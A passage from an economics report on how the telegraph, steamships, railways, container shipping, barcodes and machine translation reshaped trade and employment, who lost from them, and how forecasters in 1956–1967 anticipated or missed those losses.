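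The timing supports her conclusion, because nobody could have known in advance exactly when the cable would succeed. Laying a lasting one took five attempts over almost ten years. She also used smaller changes in the speed of news: bad weather delayed some mail ships before the cable, and occasional faults interrupted the telegraph after it. Prices in the two cities moved further apart when news was older, and each extra day of delay increased her measure of the variance by 23%.

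The main doubt about Steinwender's results is that her data begin only three months after the American Civil War ended. Cotton harvests were still about half their pre-war size, and cotton became more than a quarter cheaper in both cities between the two years. When she controlled for the amount of cotton reaching New York each day, the estimated fall in the price gap barely changed. The rise in exports is harder to separate from the post-war recovery. Her data also end after one year of the cable, before merchants had developed the trade in cotton futures that it made possible. The 8% is a total for the whole trade, so it doesn't show how planters, merchants and mill workers shared it.

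### The steamship and the countries that lost

Steam power gives some evidence on which countries gained and which lost. Pascali (2014), in *The Wind of Change*, started from the fact that sailing ships had to follow the wind. A round trip by clipper from Lisbon to Cape Verde, off West Africa, took about as long as one to Salvador in Brazil. By steamship, the trip to Cape Verde took half as long as the trip to Salvador. Steam therefore cut travel times to trading partners much more for some countries than for others, for reasons unrelated to their economies.

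Pascali divided the oceans into squares of half a degree and used data on winds and currents to calculate the fastest route between each pair of countries. The average voyage took about 42 days by sail and 20 by steam, or 16 once steamships could use the Suez Canal. He compared these times with more than 23,000 records of trade between pairs of countries from 1850 to 1900. Until 1860, sailing times helped to explain which countries traded with each other and steaming times did not, but after 1870 the reverse was true.

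Pascali estimated that the steamship caused about half of the growth in international trade over the period. He assumed that a steamship in 1900 was 50% faster than a sailing ship in 1860, which he considers conservative. Earlier economists had relied on freight rates and found a much smaller effect. Pascali objects that demand for shipping was rising at the same time, and that from the 1870s shipping lines formed cartels to fix their rates. Lower costs could therefore raise shipowners' profits instead of reducing freight rates.

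*Globalisation and economic development* (Pascali, 2017) reports that, in a sample of 36 countries, the additional trade reduced income per head on average in the short run. Population density and the share of people living in cities also fell. Countries that were already poor did worst, while countries whose rulers faced strong legal and political limits gained.

*Is globalization good?* (2017), the American Economic Association's summary of the published study, reports that the initially richest quarter of countries grew by 1.1% a year per head and the rest by 0.9%, and that the steamship accounted for about half of that gap. Trade reduced growth in income per head by a third in countries with weak institutions and increased it by a tenth in those with strong ones. Most of the losing countries were therefore still growing, but more slowly than they would have without the extra trade.

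This pattern resembles Krugman and Venables's model, in which cheaper transport concentrates industry in one region at the expense of another. Pascali's own explanation is that manufacturers need investments useful only to a particular customer or supplier, and hesitate to make them where contracts and property are insecure. He found that cheaper trade increased the share of non-agricultural exports only in countries with stronger limits on their rulers. But the American Economic Association notes that manufacturing countries tend to have better institutions, so these countries may have gained because of their industry rather than their institutions.

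There are other reasons for caution. Data on income per head in the nineteenth century exist for relatively few countries. Some of the estimated effects on population in the 2014 draft are too large to take literally. They imply that doubling trade would reduce population density by more than 80% in countries with weak institutions. The method also assumes that faster ships affected a country's development only through trade, but steamships carried emigrants and soldiers too. Emigration could have reduced population density directly, and about half of the countries with political data were colonies in 1860.

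If Pascali is broadly right, a forecaster in 1850 would have needed to know how each country was governed, and a forecast based on the average effect would have been wrong about the countries that gained.

### What American railways were worth

The value of a transport technology also depends on what people would have used in its place. In his 1964 book on railways and American growth, Robert Fogel calculated what it would have cost in 1890 to move the same farm products by river, canal and wagon, and called the additional cost the railways' "social saving". This saving came to less than 3% of national income, so he concluded that the railways had not been indispensable to growth.

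Fogel regarded the social saving as an upper bound. Suppose a farmer sends 100 tons of wheat by rail at $2 a ton, and a wagon would cost $5 a ton. The social saving is $300. But if the railway disappeared, he might send only 60 tons by wagon and sell the rest nearby, making $2 a ton less than he did by rail. He would then lose $180 on the wagons and $80 on the local sales, a total of $260. The social saving seems to overstate the loss because it leaves out how people would adapt.

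A new railway also affects counties it doesn't pass through, because their farmers face new competitors and can reach new customers by way of their neighbours. Comparing counties with and without track would therefore be misleading, so Donaldson and Hornbeck (2013), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, worked out the cheapest freight route between every pair of counties by rail and water, and used these routes to calculate each county's market access. Between 1870 and 1890, farmland became about 11% more valuable in a county whose market access rose by 10%.

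The 2013 version of *Railroads and American Economic Growth* estimated that removing every railway in 1890 would have reduced the total value of American farmland by 64%. The 2016 journal version puts the loss at 60%. Fogel had argued that Americans without railways would have dug more canals. The 2013 version estimated that feasible new waterways would have made up only 13% of the loss, and better country roads 20%.

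Donaldson and Hornbeck's 60% loss in land value amounts to just a few per cent of national income a year, which is similar to Fogel's 3%. The percentage is much larger for land because the price of land reflects all the income that buyers expect from it in future years, and because farming was only one part of the economy. Donaldson and Hornbeck disagree with Fogel much more about canals than about the total. Their result depends on a large extrapolation, since they used the effects of 20 years of growth in the network to predict the effects of losing all of it.

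Hornbeck and Rotemberg pose a more serious challenge to Fogel. Studying manufacturing in *Railroads, Reallocation, and the Rise of American Manufacturing*, they find that railways contributed substantially to growth. The social saving is an upper bound only if businesses already produce as much as is worthwhile. Suppose a factory could make another $100 of goods with $80 of labour and materials but doesn't, perhaps because it cannot borrow. If a railway brings it new customers and it expands, the economy gains $20 that would not appear in any freight bill. This is close to Krugman's reason for treating some effects that work through prices as real gains and losses.

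An assessor could make Fogel's calculation with traffic figures and freight rates. To include the gains that Hornbeck and Rotemberg describe, she would also need to predict which factories would expand and how far their output was from the right amount. The same reasoning applies to losses when a railway brings in a competitor and such a factory shrinks.

### Machine translation on eBay

Economists had an early chance to measure an effect of AI on trade when the online marketplace eBay introduced its own machine translation system for shoppers in Spanish-speaking Latin America in 2014. Shoppers could search in Spanish and read the titles of American listings in Spanish. In *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?* (2019), Erik Brynjolfsson, Xiang Hui and Meng Liu compared American sellers' exports to those countries through eBay with exports to countries where the system had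 not changed. They found that translation increased exports by 10.9%.

The increase was larger for products that take more words to describe and for less experienced buyers, as one would expect if language had been the obstacle. The comparison is also easier to interpret than the one for the container, because eBay introduced the software on a known date and did not have to rebuild ports or railways at the same time.

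The 10.9% estimate comes from a system that predates large language models and translated little more than searches and titles. A seller in 2026 can also use AI to write the full description, answer a customer's questions and deal with a complaint in Spanish, so the effect today could be much larger. But it could be smaller on eBay itself if buyers can now use the same tools to deal directly with foreign shops.

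An increase in exports on eBay also does not show how much of the trade was new. If a musician in Bogotá orders a guitar pedal from Ohio, she may have found something she could not buy at home, or she may have stopped buying from a local shop. eBay would record the same export in both cases.

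## Natural experiments on where people live and work

Trade statistics show where goods went, but not whose work disappeared as a result. To find out who gained and who lost, economists compare population, jobs and pay in different places before and after a technology arrived. For the container, they can compare places near a container port with places far from one. As with the trade estimates, nearby growth may have led to the port rather than resulted from it.

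### Harbours that were already deep

Brooks and colleagues dealt with this problem by using the depth of American harbours in 1953, before container shipping began. Container ships grew much larger than earlier cargo ships and sat deeper in the water. Dredging a shallow harbour is very expensive, so ports that were already deep could convert more cheaply. Brooks and colleagues counted a port as "very deep" if it had at least 30 feet of water. Writers on ports in 1938 and 1952 saw little commercial value in going much deeper than that, except for the largest ocean liners. The extra depth became useful only later, for reasons unrelated to how fast the surrounding counties were about to grow.

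Brooks and colleagues used each county's distance from a very deep harbour to predict its distance from a container port in 2010. They then tested whether counties predicted to be closer to a port had gained more people. Their analysis covered 3,023 counties and allowed for earlier population growth, distance from the sea, older ports and their trade, roads, railways and manufacturing.

| Distance from a container port | Extra population growth, 1950–2010 |
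|---|---|
| Under 100 km | 70% |
| 100–200 km | 33% |
| 200–300 km | 23%, but not statistically different from zero |

These figures compare each group with counties more than 300 km from any container port. If a distant county grew from 10,000 people to 15,000, a similar county within 100 km of a port would have reached about 25,500. The 70% estimate is imprecise, since the data are compatible with anything from about 20% to 140%. When Brooks and colleagues used narrower bands of distance, the effect faded out at around 300 km.

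Two checks support the method. Between 1910 and 1950, counties near very deep harbours grew no faster than others, after allowing for region and distance from the sea. Around the Great Lakes, ports adopted the container even though their harbours were not very deep, so harbour depth barely predicted which counties would be near a container port. It did not predict population growth there either. If depth had helped counties for reasons unrelated to containers, it should have predicted growth around the Great Lakes too.

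The timing is harder to explain. The nearest counties had already gained almost three-quarters of their eventual advantage by 1970, only four years after international container services began. In 1966, containers carried only 3% of the general cargo in the port of New York, according to Freeman's *Working-Class New York* (2000). Something else, such as the post-war growth of coastal suburbs, may explain part of the early gain. When Brooks and colleagues added another control for coastal location, the 70% fell to about 53%.

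The gains were largest in thinly settled places. Among counties with below-median population density in 1950, being within 100 km of a container port roughly doubled the population. In denser counties the estimated increase was 34% and not statistically different from zero. Theory had predicted larger gains in small places, and empty land was also cheap.

Jobs near the ports also increased, by about 41%, but pay per employee hardly changed. Manufacturing's share of employment did not rise noticeably, while the share in transport services rose by 0.3 percentage points. Potter's *Boxed In* compared employment in selected industries across counties from 1970 to 2007 and concluded that ports did not drive regional growth. The two studies' findings on overall growth differ, but neither provides much reason to expect that a nearby container port will protect factory jobs.

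### What happened to the distant counties

A comparison of near and far places can measure a difference between them without showing whether the country as a whole gained. In the following hypothetical case, two counties each start with 100 people and would each have reached 150 without the container:

| | Near the port | Far from the port | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 2010, without containers | 150 | 150 | 300 |
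| 2010, if the container only adds people | 255 | 150 | 405 |
| 2010, if the container only changes where people live | 189 | 111 | 300 |

In each of the last two rows, the near county ends up with 70% more people than the far one. Brooks and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate growth from relocation. They consider relocation alone very unlikely, because about half of the 1950 population would have had to move. But the US population roughly doubled over the period, and in the last row even the far county has more people than it had in 1950. The container could have produced that gap just by changing where new households settled, and it is hard to see how it could have added much to the number of Americans.

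The finding that the effect ends at 300 km therefore means only that counties beyond that distance did not differ measurably from one another. They could all have lost people to the coast, and the comparison would not show it because those counties are the baseline. A shopkeeper 500 km inland could have lost customers this way.

Averages also hide losses close to the port. Manhattan is a few kilometres from Newark, so its garment workers lived in a county that the study counts as near a container port. That county could have gained residents while its workshops closed.

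### The land a port takes

A container port also has drawbacks for the city around it. *All aboard* (Ducruet, Juhász and colleagues, 2024) finds that Seattle's port quadrupled in area between 1961 and 1973, as it adopted the container, and that its land use per unit of cargo almost doubled. The ports of Antwerp and Rotterdam take up more than 30% of their metropolitan areas. That land can no longer be used for homes or factories, and residents also live with trucks, noise and polluted air.

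Ducruet and colleagues also used natural harbour depth to compare 553 port cities worldwide between 1950 and 1990. Deeper ports attracted more ships from 1970 onwards but not before, and the increase was larger where the city had room to build. The extra shipping had no clear effect on population. Their central estimate is that doubling a city's shipping raised its population by only 0.4%, and the data are compatible with anything from a 9% fall to an 11% rise. They counted ships rather than cargo, so they may have understated the growth of ports that served the largest vessels.

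This result seems to contradict the 70% in American counties, partly because the studies made different comparisons. Ducruet and colleagues compared port cities with one another, while Brooks and colleagues compared places near a port with places far from one. Cheap freight can benefit a whole region even as the port's own city gives up land. The different comparisons cannot fully explain the gap, because Brooks and colleagues also studied 1,051 cities worldwide and found about 36% more growth within 100 km of a container port. Ducruet and colleagues suspect that North American cities responded more strongly than others.

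To estimate the effect on the whole world, Ducruet and colleagues built a general-equilibrium model in which each city divides its land between its port and its other businesses. The output of those businesses is:

output = A × N^0.84 × (1 − F)^0.16

N is the number of workers, F is the share of the city's land that the port uses, and A is productivity, which rises slightly with the city's population. If the port takes 30% of the land, the same workers produce about 5.5% less. But a bigger port also makes shipping cheaper, which helps the city's own firms and everyone who sends goods through the port.

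In the model, the container raised world welfare by 3.4%. The additional land for ports cost 0.28% of world output, which reduced the gain by about 8%. A city can also benefit from losing port traffic. When Ducruet and colleagues simulated large Chinese investments in ports elsewhere, Singapore lost about half its shipping, but its output rose by 1% because it could put the land to better use.

In the main version of the model behind this account of Singapore, ports use land but employ nobody, and everyone who wants a job has one. The 3.4% therefore leaves out the months or years that displaced workers, including longshoremen, spend looking for new work.

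### New York's docks and factories

New York's waterfront is one example of those omitted losses. More than 35,000 men registered for work there in 1954, according to Freeman. The port had 21,600 longshoremen and checkers in 1970 and about 8,000 in 1989, who moved 50% more goods than the 35,000 had. But part of the early decline occurred because, from 1953, a commission that New York and New Jersey had set up to fight crime on the docks excluded men who worked there only occasionally.

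Most of the remaining work moved across the harbour to New Jersey, which accounted for 18% of the port's longshore hirings in 1958 and 78% in 1989. Space for containers was one reason. Another was that New York's waterfront interests had kept the Port Authority, the agency the two states shared, away from the city's piers, so it invested hundreds of millions of dollars in New Jersey. The old piers were already struggling. The New York Review of Books reports that handling a ton of cargo in New York took almost 50% longer in 1956 than in 1950.

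Businesses that depended on the docks lost customers as well. Container ships stayed in port for a day instead of most of a week, so many sailors stopped going into the city. The ship chandlers, rope works and saloons along the waterfront disappeared. Greenwald's *The Political Economy of Containerization* puts dockside costs at up to half of total costs in 1950. By 1975 they had fallen to around 1%.

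In *Container Shipping and the Decline of New York, 1955–1975* (2006), Marc Levinson argues that the container was a major contributor to the collapse of the city's industrial base between 1967 and 1975. In his account, factories moved first to other parts of the United States and then abroad. He notes that almost none of the many works on New York's decline mention the port.

The garment industry had been shrinking long before that. Manhattan made half to two-thirds of all American women's clothing in 1950, according to Columbia University's *Textiles*. By Freeman's figures, New York's clothing industry employed 340,700 people that year and 241,300 in 1965, a fall of 29% before the first international container service. Over the 1950s, the South's share of American clothing jobs rose from 17% to 28%. A New York machinist who lost her job in 1960 was therefore more likely to have lost it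 to another part of the United States than to Malaysia.

Companies most often told researchers in the 1950s that they were leaving the city because they could not find suitable buildings. Large manufacturers wanted single-storey plants with good road and rail connections. The city had made the shortage worse between 1945 and 1955, when redevelopment along the East River demolished buildings that housed nearly 18,000 jobs. Companies also complained about congested streets and the cost of shipping goods through them.

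Some manufacturers moved for lower wages. In 1954 American Safety Razor, which employed 1,400 people in Brooklyn, announced that it would move to Staunton, Virginia, where a union committee found that pay was about half of New York's. The company took only 18 production workers with it. Six months after the Brooklyn plant closed, 74% of the union members surveyed were still unemployed. The container played no part in this move, which shows how hard it is to distinguish people who lost jobs because of the container from those who lost similar jobs for other reasons.

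*How New York Lost the Apparel Business* (Levinson, 2012) explains that tax policy was another cause. To help the industry modernise, the federal government in 1962 let clothing companies write off sewing machines over 9 years instead of 15, and Congress added a 7% tax credit for investment. But the new equipment suited large factories, and New York's garment makers worked mostly in small workshops in tall buildings. Companies used the tax breaks to build plants elsewhere. Like the people who designed the container, the people who designed the policy had not considered Manhattan's sewing machinists.

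The collapse after 1967 coincides better with the container, but other cities suffered just as much. McDonald (2018), in *Four Decades of Futility*, collected census figures for factory jobs in ten older industrial cities:

| City | Factory jobs, 1967 | Factory jobs, 1992 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 895,000 | 328,000 | −63% |
| Chicago | 546,000 | 187,000 | −66% |
| Detroit | 210,000 | 62,000 | −70% |
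| Baltimore | 107,000 | 38,000 | −64% |
| Pittsburgh | 86,000 | 23,000 | −73% |

Pittsburgh and Detroit had no ocean port to lose. Many of Chicago's factory jobs moved only a short distance at first. The city lost 180,000 of them between 1967 and 1977, while its Illinois suburbs gained 124,000. Trucks and highways are a more likely explanation for that move than ships.

Northern New Jersey, where the new docks were, lost 55% of its factory jobs between 1969 and 1999, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. New York City lost 68%, and the country as a whole about 8%. If the city's factories had closed mainly because the docks left, factories near the new docks should have done well. New Jersey did lose a smaller share of its factory jobs than the city, as one would expect, but the difference is small compared with the losses in both places.

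None of this rules out Levinson's broader argument that cheap freight let factories locate anywhere. If he is right, Chicago and New Jersey would have lost jobs too. The New York Fed attributes most of New Jersey's loss, and much of New York State's, to a general movement of manufacturing from crowded states to emptier ones. Cheaper transport was one reason for that movement, so the two explanations partly overlap. The container probably accelerated a decline that had already begun, but the evidence is not good enough to estimate its share.

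New York eventually recovered better than its old competitors. *Urban Colossus*, a history of the city's economy, notes that New York was the only one of the 16 largest northeastern and midwestern cities with more people than 50 years earlier. But a city can recover by attracting different people, so the recovery may have done little for someone who lost a factory job there in 1970.

### Barcodes and chain stores

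Cheap freight affects a garment worker only if shops also order foreign clothes. Retailers became much better at ordering after 1974, when American supermarkets began to scan barcodes. A scanner records each sale, so a chain can see what is selling in hundreds of shops and reorder it without counting stock by hand. In *Upstream, Downstream* (2021), Emek Basker and Timothy Simcoe studied the spread of the barcode between 1974 and 1992. Manufacturers that adopted it grew and registered more trademarks than similar companies that didn't. Imports also gained a larger share of the market in industries where more American manufacturers had adopted it.

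A domestic manufacturer that put barcodes on its products to satisfy a supermarket could therefore help build a system that made foreign products easier to sell. The evidence for the effect on imports is weaker than for the effect on manufacturers because it compares whole industries, and large retailers may have demanded barcodes in the same industries where they already planned to import more.

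Large retailers gain more from importing because finding a foreign supplier has a fixed cost. Suppose a retailer must spend $1 million to find a lamp factory in China and check its work, and then saves $2 on each lamp. A chain that sells 100,000 lamps would lose money by importing them, while one that sells a million would save $1 million overall. If the larger chain uses the savings to cut prices and open more shops, it will sell enough of other products to import those too. Basker and Pham Hoang Van modelled this process in *Wal-Mart as Catalyst to U.S.–China Trade* (2008), when Walmart accounted for about 15% of American imports of consumer goods from China. In their model, a small tariff cut can cause a large increase in imports because it also makes the chain bigger.

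### Places exposed to Chinese imports

In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson measured what the growth of these imports did to American workers. They did not look at distance from a port. They used each area's mix of industries to calculate how much new competition its workers faced:

exposureᵢ = Σⱼ (Lᵢⱼ / Lⱼ) × ΔMⱼ / Lᵢ

Here Lᵢⱼ is the number of people in area *i* who work in industry *j*, Lⱼ is the national number, and Lᵢ is the number of workers in the area. ΔMⱼ is the increase in imports of that industry's products from China. If a town has 20,000 workers and 2% of the country's toy-making jobs, and toy imports from China rise by $1 billion, its exposure is $1,000 per worker.

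Imports might also rise because Americans want more toys, and that demand would help local factories too. Autor, Dorn and Hanson therefore used the growth of Chinese exports to other rich countries, which is more likely to reflect changes in China. As McDonald reports, they found that each additional $1,000 of imports per worker reduced the local share of working-age people with a factory job by 0.6 percentage points. They attributed about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to Chinese imports, which would amount to almost a million jobs.

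Lawrence Edwards and Robert Lawrence, whom McDonald also cites, disagree and attribute very little of the decline after 2000 to trade. They point out that the trade deficit represented a similar number of jobs in 2000 and 2012, and they blame weak growth in demand. Like the comparison of counties near and far from ports, the local estimates show only that exposed places did worse than other places. Turning that into a national total requires an assumption about how the other places fared.

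Autor, Dorn and Hanson found in *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021) that the losses in exposed areas persisted to 2019, nearly a decade after import competition had levelled off. With Maggie Jones and Bradley Setzler, they followed individual workers in *Places versus People* (2025). Total employment in the exposed areas had more than recovered, but mainly because young people and immigrants took new jobs in services such as health care and retail. Few former factory workers moved into those jobs. An assessor who looked only at the number of jobs in a town in 2019 would have concluded that the harm was over.

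### Logistics, trade policy and China's reforms

Neither the quarter of lost factory jobs nor the larger increase in imports can be attributed to logistics alone, because the estimates by Autor, Dorn and Hanson include everything that made Chinese goods more competitive, from better factories to lower tariffs and cheaper freight. The timing suggests that policy changes mattered more than shipping changes after 1990. Most countries had adopted the container by 1983, but imports from China grew fastest after it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001.

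Two studies provide direct evidence of the effects of trade policy. In *The Surprisingly Swift Decline of US Manufacturing Employment* (2016), Justin Pierce and Peter Schott studied a 2000 US law that removed the threat of a sudden rise in American tariffs on Chinese goods. Employment fell most in the industries where the threatened increase had been largest. In *How Did China's WTO Entry Affect U.S. Prices?* (2020), Mary Amiti, Mi Dai, Robert Feenstra and John Romalis found that most of the effect of China's entry on American prices came from China's cuts to its own import tariffs, which gave its factories cheaper parts.

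These studies do not estimate what percentage of the effect was due to logistics, and there may be no single correct figure. Suppose a Chinese lamp costs $10 less to make than an American one, but freight adds $9 and tariffs add another $9. Importing the lamp still costs more if only freight falls, to $5, or if only tariffs fall, to $4. If both fall, they total $9, and the American factory loses the order. Since the loss requires both the container and the tariff cut, one could blame either for all of it. To foresee such a loss in 1956, someone assessing the container would have had to predict a change in Chinese economic policy more than 20 years later, as well as the trade laws that followed.

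### Delays and distances

The table below lists the cases in which researchers have identified a group or place that lost, or probably lost. It omits the telegraph, the American railways and eBay because the studies of them measured prices, trade or total gains and did not identify who lost. Delays run from the technology's first commercial use unless the table gives another starting point.

| Technology and deploying sector | Who or what place lost | Distance | Delay | Size |
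|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container: shipping lines and ports | New York longshoremen | Same harbour | 14 years to the 1970 figure, 33 to the 1989 figure | From over 35,000 workers in 1954 to 21,600 in 1970 and 8,000 in 1989, partly because of hiring reforms |
| Container: shipping lines and ports | New York factory workers | A few kilometres from the new docks, with competitors as far away as Asia | 11 to 19 years | An unknown part of a 68% fall in factory jobs from 1969 to 1999 |
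| Container: shipping lines and ports | Port cities that gave up land | Within the city | About 34 years, to 1990 | Land worth 0.28% of world output a year, in a model |
| Container: shipping lines and ports | Possibly inland American counties | Over 300 km from a container port | Up to 54 years | Unknown, because these counties are the baseline |
| Steamship: shipping lines | Countries with weak institutions | Often another continent | Up to 30 years after steam came to dominate trade routes around 1870 | Growth in income per head lower by a third |
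| Container and barcode: shipping lines and retailers | American factory towns | An ocean away from the competing factories | 34 to 51 years after the container, 16 to 33 after the barcode | About a quarter of factory jobs lost from 1990 to 2007, including the effects of trade policy and China's reforms |

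## What forecasters said at the time

Most of these losses took ten years or more to appear, so there would have been time to prepare if someone had foreseen them. Many people published forecasts in those years, and some of them knew New York's port and factories extremely well.

### A projection to 1985

In 1956, the year the *Ideal-X* left Newark, the Regional Plan Association, a non-profit research group, asked Harvard's Graduate School of Public Administration to study the New York region and project its economy and population to 1985. The region covered 22 counties, including Newark's, and had about 16 million people. In *The Three Faces of New York*, a review in Dissent, the sociologist Daniel Bell called the results the most exhaustive analysis of the area in three decades. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $240,000 and the Ford Foundation added matching support, according to *Projecting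 “Spread City”*, Ekman's history of the project.

The economist Raymond Vernon led the team, which published ten volumes. One covered freight and another covered industries including clothing, so the team was as well placed as anyone to see how the container might affect sewing machinists.

They mainly extended existing trends, often starting from national figures. As a simplified example, suppose an industry employs 1 million people nationally and grows by 1% a year, while the region's share of it falls from 30% by half a percentage point a year. After 25 years the industry employs about 1.28 million people and the region's share is 17.5%, so the region has about 224,000 of the jobs, down from 300,000. This method can predict a large decline only if the decline has already begun.

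Vernon's team also overruled its models. When a result seemed too improbable to take seriously, Vernon wrote, "we did not hesitate to bend our results away" from it. This is a sensible way to catch errors, but it also removes correct results that are surprising. If a model had shown New York losing nearly two-thirds of its factory jobs in 25 years, as the city later did, the team would probably have changed the result.

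*Metropolis 1985*, Vernon's summary, appeared in 1960. Gans, in his 1961 review *New York in 25 Years*, listed its main projections, and later figures make it possible to check them:

| Projection | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The region's economy grows, but more slowly than the country's | Employment grew much more slowly than in the country as a whole |
| Jobs increase fastest in the outer counties | The city's share of the region's factory jobs fell from 56% in 1953 to less than half by 1966 |
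| The region's share of national factory jobs falls | From 1969 to 1999 the city lost 68% of its factory jobs and northern New Jersey 55%, against 8% nationally |
| More people work in professional, managerial and government services | Employment shifted dramatically from goods to services |
| The city becomes less dominant but remains by far the largest employer | The number of jobs in the city fell substantially for much of the period |

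The outcomes for total employment and services come from *All That Is Solid Melts into Air* (Gurwitz, 2019), which uses the team's successes and mistakes to identify the global, national and local changes that reshaped the region. The figures on the city's share of factory jobs come from Freeman.

The forecasters got the directions right, but most of these projections concern shares and rates of growth, which are a poor guide to how many people will lose their jobs. Even a correct forecast of a city's share of factory jobs doesn't show whether the city will lose any. Suppose a region has 100 factory jobs and 56 of them are in the city. If the city's share falls to 43% while the region's total rises to 130, the city still has 56 jobs. If the total instead falls to 70, the city has only 30.

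### The critics

Gans blamed the report's weaknesses on two assumptions: that current economic and population trends would continue, and that governments would mostly keep their policies. Robert Wood, a political scientist who wrote the volume on the region's governments, was the only team member to object openly. He argued that politics creates markets as well as responding to them, so a projection that holds policy constant may be badly wrong. When he raised this early on, officials of the Regional Plan Association replied that it sounded like planning, which was "taboo".

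Events soon supported Wood. The tax breaks of 1962 drew clothing factories away from New York. Levinson reports that the *Daily News Record*, a clothing industry newspaper, predicted that year that the change would "spur new plant construction". It did, but nobody seems to have expected so much of the construction to be outside New York. Wood's objection would not have helped much, because he warned that policy might change but did not predict which policy or in what direction.

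Bell made a similar complaint about the method. Vernon's summary "simply extrapolates", he wrote, "and calls it analysis". He also thought the team should have named the people who controlled New York's economy and asked what they intended to do. This would have been good advice for the port, because the Port Authority bought the land for its Elizabeth container terminal in 1956, and an interviewer could have asked its managers what they planned to put there.

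Much later, the writer Jane Jacobs called the projections a self-fulfilling prophecy because officials had treated them as advice. If she was right, the team predicted the growth of the suburbs correctly partly because its projections helped cause it. But factories were leaving the city before the first volume came out, so the projections can explain only some of the movement.

### What the freight expert expected

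Benjamin Chinitz, who wrote the volume on freight, *Freight and the Metropolis* (1960), expected the container to help New York. According to Levinson's *The Box*, Chinitz thought the region's factories would ship goods to the South more cheaply than factories elsewhere in the North. He expected little effect on clothing, the region's largest manufacturing industry, because he did not think it was sensitive to transport costs. Levinson comments that Chinitz never considered that cheap shipping might destroy much of American manufacturing.

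A New York clothing workshop's own freight bill didn't show how much its competitors' costs protected it. Blouses are light and valuable, so from the workshop's position it was reasonable to think that clothing was not sensitive to transport costs. In a hypothetical case, a New York blouse costs $4.00, including 10 cents for freight. A foreign factory can sew the same blouse for $2.50, but freight, theft, insurance, duty and delay add $1.70, for a total of $4.20. If containers save the workshop 5 cents per blouse and the factory 40 cents, the New York blouse costs $3.95 and the foreign one $3.80, so a department store would switch to the foreign supplier.

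Chinitz had considered the customers that New York's factories could reach, but not the competitors who could reach those customers too. The Port Authority did much the same in 1967 when it considered what new trade the container might create. It gave two examples, both of Americans who would sell more abroad. A citrus grower hoped to compete with Israeli fruit in southern Europe, and a maker of surgical instruments might start exporting again if thieves could no longer get at his shipments.

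Forecasters could also have looked for people at risk by counting the jobs that depended on the port. At least 90,000 factory jobs in New York were directly connected to it in 1956, according to D'Eramo, in *Dock Life*. That count would have been a useful warning, but the city lost 567,000 factory jobs between 1967 and 1992. Even if every job connected to the port had been among them, the count would have covered less than a sixth of the losses.

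Levinson criticizes Chinitz with hindsight and may be too harsh. Clothing jobs were leaving New York for other parts of the United States well before international container services began, and the container's share of the later losses is unknown. Chinitz was wrong to expect the container to help New York's factories, but he may have been right that other costs mattered more to garment makers in the years just after he wrote.

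Vernon came closer to predicting the outcome in a later article, published in 1966, on what economists now call the product cycle. He argued that companies first make a new product near their customers and designers, and may move production to poorer countries once the design has settled. This suggests that a good economist of the period could have imagined American factories losing work to distant ones. The New York team knew enough to ask about this possibility, but nothing in its method prompted it to.

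### The forecasts of 1967

By 1967 container ships were crossing the Atlantic and forecasters had much more evidence. The British Transport Docks Board, which ran many of Britain's ports, commissioned McKinsey to study the consequences of containers. *Container Drill* (1967), a sceptical column in the trade magazine Commercial Motor, reported McKinsey's main conclusions, which were that containers would halve total transport costs, move freight from road to rail and concentrate the transport industry in a few large companies.

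In McKinsey's best-known forecast, made in 1966, its consultants reasoned that cargo in containers was becoming like any other bulk cargo, so container ships might grow as oil tankers had and eventually carry more than 10,000 boxes. The first purpose-built ships carried about 1,000. By 2017 shipowners were taking delivery of vessels with room for more than 21,000 twenty-foot containers, according to *Where we have been*, a history published by the transport insurer TT Club. McKinsey co-wrote that history, so it had an incentive to include a forecast that came true.

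The forecast that container shipping would consolidate into a few large companies also came true, but slowly. The five largest container lines had 27% of the market in 1996, almost 30 years after the report, and 64% by 2018. The forecast that transport costs would halve is harder to judge, because freight rates leave out much of what the container saved.

Predictions about ports were right in general and often wrong in detail. Commercial Motor's *Get into the Container Business, NAWK Told* (1967) reported that in April 1967 Dudley Perkins, head of the Port of London Authority, forecast a maximum of three container ports and ten inland depots. Six months later, Commercial Motor's *£600m that could be the cost of the 'container revolution'* (1967) reported a speech in which the Docks Board's chairman, S. A. Finnis, named two ports that were already handling containers and six more where construction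 was under way. Perkins was right that traffic would concentrate, but The New York Times notes that Felixstowe, a small town, won 40% of Britain's container traffic while London and Liverpool declined.

Finnis also quoted estimates that Britain would need to invest up to £600 million and could save as much as £250 million a year. He expected containers to stimulate international trade, so its growth was not a surprise. But one can't tell from a forecast of more trade which workers will face new competitors.

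Arthur D. Little, another consulting firm, published a study in 1967, which Levinson cites in *Container Shipping and the Decline of New York, 1955–1975*. The study's title describes it as a "port-to-port analysis" of the North Atlantic with an outlook to 1970. An assessment with that scope would have stopped at the docks and looked only three years ahead, so it could have been correct in every detail without covering the effects on garment workers.

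Forecasters saw the danger to dockworkers but disagreed about it. In November 1966 a representative of the shipping lines warned in New Zealand that containers would make ports and other assets redundant and disrupt the lives of port workers, as The Press reported in *Container-Cargo Problems* (1966). The Port Authority was more optimistic. It said in 1967 that no regular longshoreman had lost his job because of containers, and that regular dockworkers could expect steadier employment.

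The Port Authority's own figures, however, implied that much of the old waterfront would have no work. The Authority expected containers to carry 8.8 million tons of New York's foreign trade in 1975. A container berth could handle 500,000 tons a year, so about 18 berths would be enough. A conventional berth handled 70,000 to 110,000 tons, so the same cargo would have needed at least 80 of them. Anyone could have worked this out without knowing exactly how many longshoremen each berth employed.

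The Port Authority had reached the 8.8 million tons by sorting the port's 1964 trade by product and country, estimating how much of each product would suit a container, and assuming that the total would grow by 22% by 1975. It then added an allowance for military cargo, traffic from other ports and new trade. Levinson writes that forecasters in the following decades usually took the same approach, assuming that existing trade would continue and gradually move into containers. They could predict how many cranes a port would need this way, but they treated the pattern of trade as fixed when the container was about to help change it.

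### Reviews of many forecasts

These examples come from one technology, and historians tend to remember the most striking ones. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared a large number of American predictions with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

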